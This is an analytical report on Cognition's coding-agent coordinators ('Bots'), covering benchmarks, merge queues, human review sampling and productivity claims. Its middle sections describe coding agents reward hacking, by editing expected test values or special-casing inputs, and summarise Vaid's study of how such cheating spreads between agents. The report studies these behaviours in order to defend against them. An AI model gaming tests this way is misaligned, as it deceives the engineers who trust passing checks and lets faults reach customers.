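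A person then decides whether this is the screen the shop wanted. It may take someone who knows the business to realize that the courier doesn't allow the shop to show a driver's location. Reviewers are more likely to miss a small error in the tenth long change of the afternoon than in the first. Once someone approves the screen, the version-control software merges its code, unless another change has edited the same lines.

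### FrontierCode and what maintainers would merge

Code can pass every test and still not be good enough to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which models with high scores on older coding benchmarks often wrote changes that the people who maintain a project's code wouldn't accept. Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark is meant to measure whether code is good enough to merge.

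More than 20 maintainers wrote the first version's 150 tasks, using 36 open-source projects, and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent gets a short request and the project's guidelines for testing and style, and has to infer the rest. Hidden tests and the maintainer's list of criteria determine the grade. The criteria cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's conventions.

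Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse any change that failed them. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times and averaged the results. If two attempts fail a blocker and the others score 70%, 80% and 90%, the average score is 48%, although 60% of the attempts cleared the blockers. The share of changes without a blocking fault is at least as high as the score, so a score of 48% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 48% of the changes.

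Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, is a harder test than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug in similar parts of the code when the user has reported it in only one. For example, an agent told that a shop's basket accepts expired discount codes should also check the "Buy now" button.

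| Model | Version 2.0 score | Version 1.1 score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

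The 1.1 scores are for the 100 hardest tasks, which is probably why they are lower than some of the scores for cheaper models in the section on setting up a Bot.

The top two models lost about ten points on the new version, while the others lost 19 to 27. A Bot that uses cheaper models to save money should therefore probably give them only small, fully specified changes.

Cognition sells coding agents and also runs this test. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used a version 1.1 score to advertise its own model as nearly equal to Claude Fable 5.1 and 64% cheaper. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check. However, Cognition published version 2.0 results in which SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among these eight models, and a company trying to flatter its own model would be unlikely to publish that. Cognition also has a less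 obvious interest in hard tests, because low scores support its argument that customers need a good product built around the models.

FrontierCode measures single models on single tasks, without a Bot's coordinator or reviewers, so it can't show how often a Bot's changes deserve merging. It does give some evidence that human reviewers also miss problems. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that people approved and the project merged. Cognition says its audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged code, and one found a security vulnerability.

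### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Two agents' changes can each work alone but break the shop when combined. Suppose one agent makes the country code compulsory for every address, while another adds collection from a store and saves the store's address without a country code. The agents edit different files, so the changes merge without a conflict. Both pass CI because each agent tested its work against a copy of the code without the other change. Once both are merged, customers can't place a collection order.

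A merge queue prevents many of these failures by testing each change together with the latest main code and all the changes ahead of it. If the country-code change goes first, the collection change fails its test and goes back to its agent. The Bot should generally put changes to shared rules and formats ahead of the features that depend on them, so that the agents building those features discover the problem.

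The queue makes changes wait to merge. If CI takes 20 minutes and the queue tests one change at a time, the team can merge at most 72 changes a day. Testing changes in groups is faster. If each change has an independent 5% chance of failing, a group of four will pass about 81% of the time. If the queue retests all four separately after a failure, it needs about 1.7 runs per group on average instead of four. But a bad change then delays the good changes in its group. The queue also catches the collection bug only if some test places a collection order, so the shop has to maintain tests of whole customer journeys as well.

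### Reviewers that make the author's mistakes

Adding a second agent to review the first one's code helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of changes contain a bug and the reviewer catches 80% of those bugs, so 2% of changes still have a bug after review. If half the bugs instead come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, and it catches none of those but 80% of the rest, 6% of changes still have a bug.

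Using a model from a different lab for the review should reduce this problem. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, reports that different models found mostly different bugs. This supports mixing models, although some of the extra findings may be false alarms. A second reviewer therefore costs money and also takes engineers' time, because they have to decide which findings are real.

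Using a different model for the reviewer won't help if the mistake is in the instructions. If the Bot tells the author and the reviewer that an order can have only one address, both will treat the code for a second address as a bug. The reviewer should get the original goal and the team's decisions file instead of the Bot's summary. The extra reading raises the bill, but it gives the reviewer a chance to notice the Bot's mistake.

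### Tests that agents weaken

An agent told to make a failing test pass can do so without fixing the bug. In the example of the discount code that customers could use twice, the test expected a total of £36 for its basket, but the iPhone app charged £32.40. An agent could change the expected total to £32.40. It could also leave the test alone and write code that returns £36 for that basket, while customers with other baskets could still use the discount code twice. Both are reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

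The shop can start by having CI run the old versions of the tests on the new code and flag every changed or deleted test for a person to read. This takes time because many test changes are legitimate, such as a new total after the shop raises its prices. Flagging also misses an agent that writes special code for one basket. Hidden tests, which the agent can't read, catch this better because they can use a basket of £57 or three different codes. But someone has to write and update them, and when one fails, the agent gets less information about what to fix.

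### How cheating spreads from one agent to another

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up this kind of cheating from one another. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it.

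In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file containing their teammates' earlier code, with each piece marked accepted if it had passed the visible tests and rejected if it hadn't. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

In the first round, when the file was empty and agents had no one to copy, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it. A Bot's goal could easily contain a similar sentence, such as "Keep going until CI passes."

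Rejecting a cheat did surprisingly little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In another, Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, and most agents copied it even when the label was "rejected". Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater.

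Vaid gives two explanations that fit these results. First, agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission, and some cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Second, the cheat shows other agents how to pass the faulty test, which all the honest solutions had failed. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but the method stays in the file for the next agent to use.

Warnings worked better, if they came early. When the cheat had no label and an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated. When the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated. In a separate experiment with one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

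Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabeled code from six neighbors. With one cheater planted at the start, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. In these networks, the cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, and all 3,055 agents given one followed the rule.

### How far this applies to a Bot's team

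A Bot's agents also work from shared code, and CI marks their changes as passed or failed. If one agent's cheat gets into the main codebase, later agents can read it and may take it for the team's normal practice. The cheat could also spread through the Bot's memory, for instance in a note that a certain trick gets the discount test to pass.

Vaid's experiment differs from a typical Devin project in important ways. Vaid gave every agent a problem that it couldn't solve honestly, whereas most tests in a real project can be passed honestly. Vaid's agents also worked on the same problem, while a Bot usually gives its agents different ones. And Devin's child sessions don't automatically see one another's failed attempts. The closest match is probably a retry, when a coordinator ends a failed session and starts a new one on the same task. If the coordinator gives the new agent the rejected code,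 that agent is in much the same position as Vaid's agents. It would be safer to describe the problem in words and leave out the code, though Vaid didn't test whether removing a rejected cheat stops other agents from copying it.

Starting new sessions may reduce cheating. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

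The choice of model also matters. About 80% of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. But in another study that Vaid cites, an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a customer shouldn't assume one company's models are immune. The percentages will differ for a Bot, and nobody seems to have published any. The study is still a good reason to treat the first cheat as a problem for the whole team.

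### Which changes a person should read

In May, Cognition's *Fast and Comprehensive Code Review, Now in Windsurf* (2026) described review and verification as the emerging bottleneck. If the shop's agents produce 100 changes a week and an engineer needs 15 minutes to read each one properly, reading them all takes 25 hours. The engineer should spend most of the review time on changes where a mistake would do the most damage, and some of it on changes chosen at random.

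| Type of change | What to read |
|---|---|
| Payments, login, personal data or the structure of the database | All of them, in full |
| Existing tests, CI settings, .gitattributes or instructions to agents | All of them, in full |
| Formats or rules that several agents rely on | All of them, in full |
| The first change of a new kind, or one with unresolved review findings | All of them, in full |
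| Everything else | One in five, chosen at random |

Suppose 20 of the week's changes are in the first four rows. The engineer reads those and a random 16 of the other 80, which takes nine hours. An ordinary program should choose the 16 after the agents have finished, so that the selection isn't available to the Bot or its agents while they work. For each change they read, the engineer should compare the code with the original request and check that the new test fails when the change is removed.

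One clean sample isn't strong evidence. If 4 of the 80 routine changes have a serious fault, reading 16 gives about a 60% chance of finding at least one. Over four such weeks, the chance rises to about 97%. If only one change is faulty, the engineer will probably miss it that week, so the most dangerous kinds of change shouldn't be in the random group or eligible for any automatic approval, including by Cognition's Autoapprover, which is in beta.

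A minor fault in the sample, such as a confusing error message, is a reason to read two in five changes the following week. After a serious fault, the team should stop merging that type of change until it knows why the earlier checks missed the fault.

If even one cheat passes CI, all merging should stop. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The agents can keep working on their own branches while the engineer reverses the change, repairs any faulty test and warns every running agent. The engineer should also delete any note about the cheat from the Bot's memory. Before merging resumes, someone should read every change merged into the main codebase since the cheat, including those the random sample skipped.

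## What the reported results show about the coordination bottleneck

Cognition justifies Bots by arguing that directing agents now holds engineering teams back more than writing code does. The best test would compare how many hours people spend on a finished project with and without a Bot, but Cognition doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. Most of the available figures are pull request counts or measures of how fast customers are adopting the product.

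### Merged pull requests per message

The most relevant figure is that beta testers merged 4.5 times as many pull requests per message they sent. This figure presumably comes from Cognition's own records and compares Bots with ordinary Devin sessions. Cognition doesn't appear to have published the number of testers, the period measured, or the earlier number of pull requests per message.

The ratio is useful because an engineer who sends fewer messages for the same work has less dispatching to do. But it can rise for other reasons. If a Bot splits one change into three pull requests, the ratio triples. Scheduled work also raises it. For example, kickflow's Bot starts its run at six every morning without a message from anyone. Beta testers may also have chosen jobs that suited the Bots best, such as long lists of similar fixes. A message that sets a goal for the next month also probably takes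 longer to write than "fix the postcode field".

### One engineer's 1,900 pull requests a week

One engineer reportedly went from 50 pull requests a week to about 1,900. In a 40-hour week, that leaves about 76 seconds for each pull request, even if the engineer does nothing else. Spending ten minutes reading each one would take about 317 hours, a full week's work for eight people.

The engineer therefore can't have reviewed most of the 1,900 pull requests carefully. Colleagues or AI reviewers may have done so, or the changes may have been very small. Limited review by the engineer could be sensible for mechanical edits that tests can check, but not for changes to a payment system. The result also comes from one person, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure how much useful work they contained.

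### Growth in use and sales

Cognition has also reported several growth figures, but only one is specifically about Bots.

| Figure | Source | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of Bots up tenfold | Cognition, reported by Shao | Two weeks of early access | Dozens of customers |
| Daily merged Devin pull requests up 95% | Cognition | September to early December 2026 | All of Devin |
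| Cognition's own merged pull requests up fortyfold | Cognition's Tokyo keynote, reported by DeveloperZine | One year | Cognition's own development |
| Enterprise license sales in Japan up about ninefold | Cognition, reported by DeveloperZine | One year | Sales in Japan |
| Annualized revenue up from nearly $900 million to over $1.4 billion | Cognition | September to early December 2026 | The whole company |

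The tenfold rise shows that early customers were keen to try Bots, but not how much they used it. "Use" could mean people, sessions or ACUs, and new products often grow quickly from a small base. In December, Cognition called Bots its fastest-growing product yet, without giving a number.

Most of the fortyfold rise came before the launch, because the Tokyo keynote was only a week later. If growth was steady all year, the number doubled about every ten weeks, and the final week added only about 7%. Cognition's staff may have used Bots before the launch, but most of the increase probably came from better models, ordinary Devin sessions and hiring. For example, if the company doubled its number of engineers that year, the rise per engineer was twentyfold.

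The 95% rise has the same problem. Bots had been public for only 16 days when Cognition reported it, and the total includes new customers as well as existing ones who got more done.

### Monster Walk

Monster Walk, a mobile game, is closer to the kind of project Cognition has in mind. A Bot works on the game with about 20 AI teammates, and the owner checks in four times a day.

Building a game like Monster Walk tests coordination more than fixing slow code does, because the parts of a game depend on one another. If one agent changes how fast a monster moves, another may have to adjust the levels, and a third the animation. In 2025, Yan used a mobile game to illustrate what goes wrong when several agents each build a part. If Monster Walk's parts fit together well, that is some evidence that this problem has become easier to solve.

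If each of the four daily check-ins takes 15 minutes, the owner spends an hour a day on the project, or three minutes per teammate. If each takes two hours, the project is a full-time job of eight hours a day. Most of the check-in time might go to playing the game and deciding whether it is fun, which no automatic test can do.

Coordination may also be easier here than at a large company, because the owner can decide what the game should be like without getting a product manager, a designer and a security team to agree. To judge how much the Bot helps, readers would need to know how much time the owner spent directing agents before using it, what the agents cost, and how many bugs players find. The check-ins do suggest that one person can keep a large team of agents going without watching it all day.

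### What other customers have reported

The kickflow account is more detailed, although the project needed less coordination. Setting up the Bot took 芳賀 about 45 minutes, and the first pull request arrived after about 25 minutes. On its first run, the Bot started work on four improvements without asking. It sent 芳賀 two others for a decision, each with a recommendation. One resembled a change the team had rejected, and the other might have altered how search behaved. 芳賀 only had to accept the recommendations.

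This reduces the work of dispatching, because an engineer would otherwise have had to search the monitoring data, choose the problems and start a session for each. The Bot also checks rejected pull requests so that it doesn't propose the same idea again.

芳賀 listed five pull requests with promising measured effects, including one that cut a list screen's database queries by about 94% and its response time by about 64%. None of the five had been merged when 芳賀 wrote, so they would not have counted toward merged pull requests per message. The Bot also sensibly starts no new improvements once ten pull requests are waiting for review, so when the queue is full, kickflow gets more improvements only as fast as people review them.

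The Bot still needed some direction. It wrongly assumed that kickflow's automatic merging applied to its own pull requests, so it turned one back into a draft. 芳賀 recommends explaining a repository's unusual practices to the Bot at the start.

Accounts from the named early customers are less helpful. In its December announcement, Cognition says Decagon used Devin to build its system for running AI models and lists Fireworks AI as a customer, but it doesn't connect either example to Bots. The Reducto results described earlier are for Devin Oncall.

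Other customers have reported large gains from Devin in general. One engineer at Mercor estimated being at least 10 to 15 times more productive, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity. At RV Tech, a joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, engineers now review Devin's analysis of customer reports instead of doing the first investigation themselves. Rachleff and colleagues report that this let one team move several engineers back to product work. This is better evidence of saved time, but it concerns investigating faults, not managing a long project.

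Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, told investors in October that Devin had made in-house development more efficient. The bank had brought work in-house and cut its spending on technology vendors by 30% in a year as a result. That figure doesn't include the cost of Citigroup's own employees doing the work, so the bank's total saving may be smaller.

### A test with invented numbers

Suppose an engineer needs 100 pull requests. Without a Bot, the engineer takes two minutes to message an agent about each one and ten minutes to review it. The messages take 200 minutes and the reviews take 1,000, for a total of 1,200 minutes.

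Suppose that with a Bot, each message produces 4.5 pull requests. The engineer sends about 22 messages, which take 44 minutes. The reviews still take 1,000 minutes, so the total is 1,044 minutes, a saving of 13%. Even a Bot that needed no messages would save only 17%.

The saving also depends on the messages staying short. If an engineer takes nine minutes instead of two to message a Bot, because they have to explain a larger goal, they save no time.

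If the engineer instead keeps sending 100 messages, the Bot produces 450 pull requests, which take 75 hours to review. The team gets much more done, but the engineer has far more work than before.

Two minutes per message probably underestimates the work a Bot takes over. An engineer running agents by hand also has to notice stuck sessions, pass on decisions and choose the order of merges. If this takes another ten minutes per pull request and the Bot takes over eight of those minutes, the saving is much larger. The table compares this with the effect of AI taking over some or all of the review.

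| Invented case, for 100 pull requests | Without a Bot | With a Bot | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews each one for ten minutes | 1,200 minutes | 1,044 minutes | 13% |
| AI review reduces the person's part to two minutes | 400 minutes | 244 minutes | 39% |
| No person reviews anything | 200 minutes | 44 minutes | 78% |
| Ten-minute reviews, plus ten minutes of supervision that the Bot cuts to two | 2,200 minutes | 1,244 minutes | 43% |

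The Bot saves 156 minutes in each of the first three rows. The percentage rises only because the engineer spends less time on review, and AI review could reduce that time without a Bot. Going from the first row to the second saves 800 minutes, about five times as much as the Bot does.

The last row is more favorable to Cognition's claim. If supervision takes as long as review, a Bot can save a lot of time even when a person reads every change. The claim therefore depends mainly on how long engineers supervise agents between the first message and the review, which the number of pull requests per message doesn't measure.

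### How often people review Devin's changes

Some engineers already skip reviewing Devin's changes. *Devin* (Amplifying, 2026) tracks the agent's activity on public GitHub repositories. In its sample of 120 Devin pull requests merged in late July and August, before Bots launched, only 18.3% had a review by another person. The rate was 51.6% in repositories that belonged to a company or had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

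In the invented example, the Bot's saving rises from 13% to 41% if a person reviews 18 of the 100 pull requests, and to 22% if a person reviews 52. A team that rarely reviews code will therefore save a larger share of its time with a Bot, but faults are more likely to reach customers.

These percentages probably don't apply to most of Cognition's enterprise customers. Amplifying can't see private repositories, and many public ones are personal projects where only the person who requested a change could review it. That person may have read the code without leaving a review on GitHub. Amplifying also found that 70.4% of Devin's pull requests were eventually merged, but it warns that a merged change isn't necessarily correct.

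Half of the sampled changes were merged within 23 minutes. For those with a human review, the median was about 1.8 hours. Most of that time could be waiting, so the figure doesn't show how long the reviews took.

### Studies of engineers' time

Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 also points to review as a major limit, although most of it measures output or delays, not hours of work.

*Agentic Code Review* discusses an analysis by GitClear, a company that measures software development. Developers using AI produced roughly four times as much code but delivered only about 12% more. GitClear's Bill Harding attributes part of that gain to stronger developers being more common in the AI group. Someone has to review all the extra code, but this doesn't prove that review caused the gap, since some of that code may have been unnecessary.

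Waiting for a review can matter more than the review itself. LinearB, another company that measures software teams, analyzed about a million pull requests and found that they waited an average of more than four days before a reviewer looked at them, according to Codegen, a maker of coding agents. If a Bot finishes a change in an afternoon and the change then waits four days, doubling the Bot's speed will hardly affect the finish date. Some very long waits may raise the average, though, and Devin's public pull requests move much faster.

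AI-written code may also need more careful reading. LogRocket's *AI coding tools shift bottleneck to review* cites a 2025 CodeRabbit study that found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in code written by people. The article also reports that nearly half of developers find debugging AI output slower than fixing a person's code. CodeRabbit sells code review, so it has a commercial interest in the study's result. Models have also improved a great deal since then, so the difference may now be smaller.

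In December 2025, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, argued that review takes a growing share of engineers' time as writing code takes less. This can happen even if review takes no longer than before. If an engineer still reviews for 10 hours but writes for 5 hours instead of 30, review goes from a quarter of the time to two-thirds. Truell made the argument while announcing that Cursor had bought Graphite, a code-review company, for more than $290 million.

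Results also vary widely between companies. Cognition and the consulting firm McKinsey cite a McKinsey survey of 334 leaders of product or engineering teams from the second quarter of 2026. According to Dina (2026), in *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies*, AI more than doubled productivity in the top quarter of organizations, but productivity fell in 30% of all organizations surveyed. Both firms have an interest in suggesting that companies need help using AI well. Still, with results this uneven, a few successful customers can't show what a typical customer should expect.

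Companies are already trying to reduce review time. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend*, a tool at Uber estimates the risk of each change and draws attention to it. Cloudflare, Faire and HubSpot have built their own AI review tools. If these tools work well, coordination will take up a larger share of the remaining time, and Bots will become more useful.

*The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on code review, compares bottlenecks in software development with those in the history of the textile industry, where faster weaving made yarn scarce and faster spinning then made fiber scarce. The bottleneck for software teams may shift in a similar way, with coordination limiting one project and review limiting the next.

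### Cognition's reply

According to Tacit, an AI-written analysis, Cognition called code review the bottleneck when it introduced Devin Review in January 2026. Tacit describes the claim as plausible but unproven. When selling Bots, however, Cognition has blamed coordination. The two claims are compatible if teams need help with both, but Cognition hasn't published figures that show whether coordination or review takes more time.

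Wu argues more broadly that better models make the product around them more important, and rejects the idea that AI will become so capable that "nothing else will matter at all". Early versions of GitHub Copilot suggested code that a programmer could accept or ignore, but an engineer working with a Bot has much more to discuss. Wu compares this to colleagues in an office, who use whiteboards and scratch paper and try out what others have built.

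This is a reasonable response to the calculation above, because better ways to inspect the work could shorten each review. If a video of the finished screen cut the average review from ten minutes to six, the engineer would save 400 minutes on 100 pull requests, compared with the 156 minutes saved on messages. A Bot that also combined related questions and explained its decisions clearly could save more.

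But the argument supports using Bots to inspect work at least as much as using it to coordinate work. It also doesn't show that engineers need Cognition's product in particular. OpenAI and Anthropic can build similar tools, and better models may need fewer instructions and make fewer mistakes that a person has to find.

### A trial that could settle the question

A fair trial would compare pairs of similar projects, such as two iPhone apps of about the same size that need Android versions, or two features that each need a database table, server code and a new screen. A coin toss would decide which project in each pair gets a Bot, and an engineer would run the Devin agents by hand on the other.

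Both groups would use the same model versions, tests, AI reviewers and rules about which changes a person must read. Otherwise, a Bot could appear to save time because it had a better model or its team skipped reviews. The engineers should have similar experience and practice with their method before the trial starts. Some pairs of projects should consist of many independent fixes, and others of parts that depend on one another, since a Bot may help much more with one kind than the other.

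The trial should measure four results:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Human hours | Everyone's time spent planning, writing messages, supervising agents, answering questions, reviewing and repairing |
| Cost | The bill for the agents plus the cost of those hours |
| Defects | Failures in hidden tests, and faults found in the 60 days after release |
| Time to finish | Days from setting the goal to releasing a version that meets it |

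Engineers should record their time as they work, because estimates made weeks later would be unreliable. The people who judge the software shouldn't know which version a Bot coordinated. The results should leave out the number of pull requests, which either group could inflate.

The trial would need quite a few projects to detect a small saving. If the saving in human hours averaged 13%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between pairs, researchers would need about 42 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If the saving averaged about 40%, fewer than ten pairs would be enough.

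A third group could use an ordinary Devin session that starts child sessions. If it did as well as the Bot, the benefit would come from having a coordinator at all, and the Bot's memory and schedules would add little. This comparison matters most for multi-week projects, where a Bot should have its greatest advantage.

McKinsey's alliance with Cognition could provide some of the data, because McKinsey plans to measure clients' cost, speed and quality before they start using Devin. But both firms earn money from selling Devin, so an independent group should choose the measures in advance and publish every result, including those from abandoned projects.

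If the Bot group spends fewer hours in total than the other group and its software has no more defects, Cognition's claim is right for projects of that kind. If supervision takes ten hours less but review takes ten hours more, the Bot has only moved the bottleneck from supervision to review. The team might still want the Bot if the project finishes two weeks earlier.
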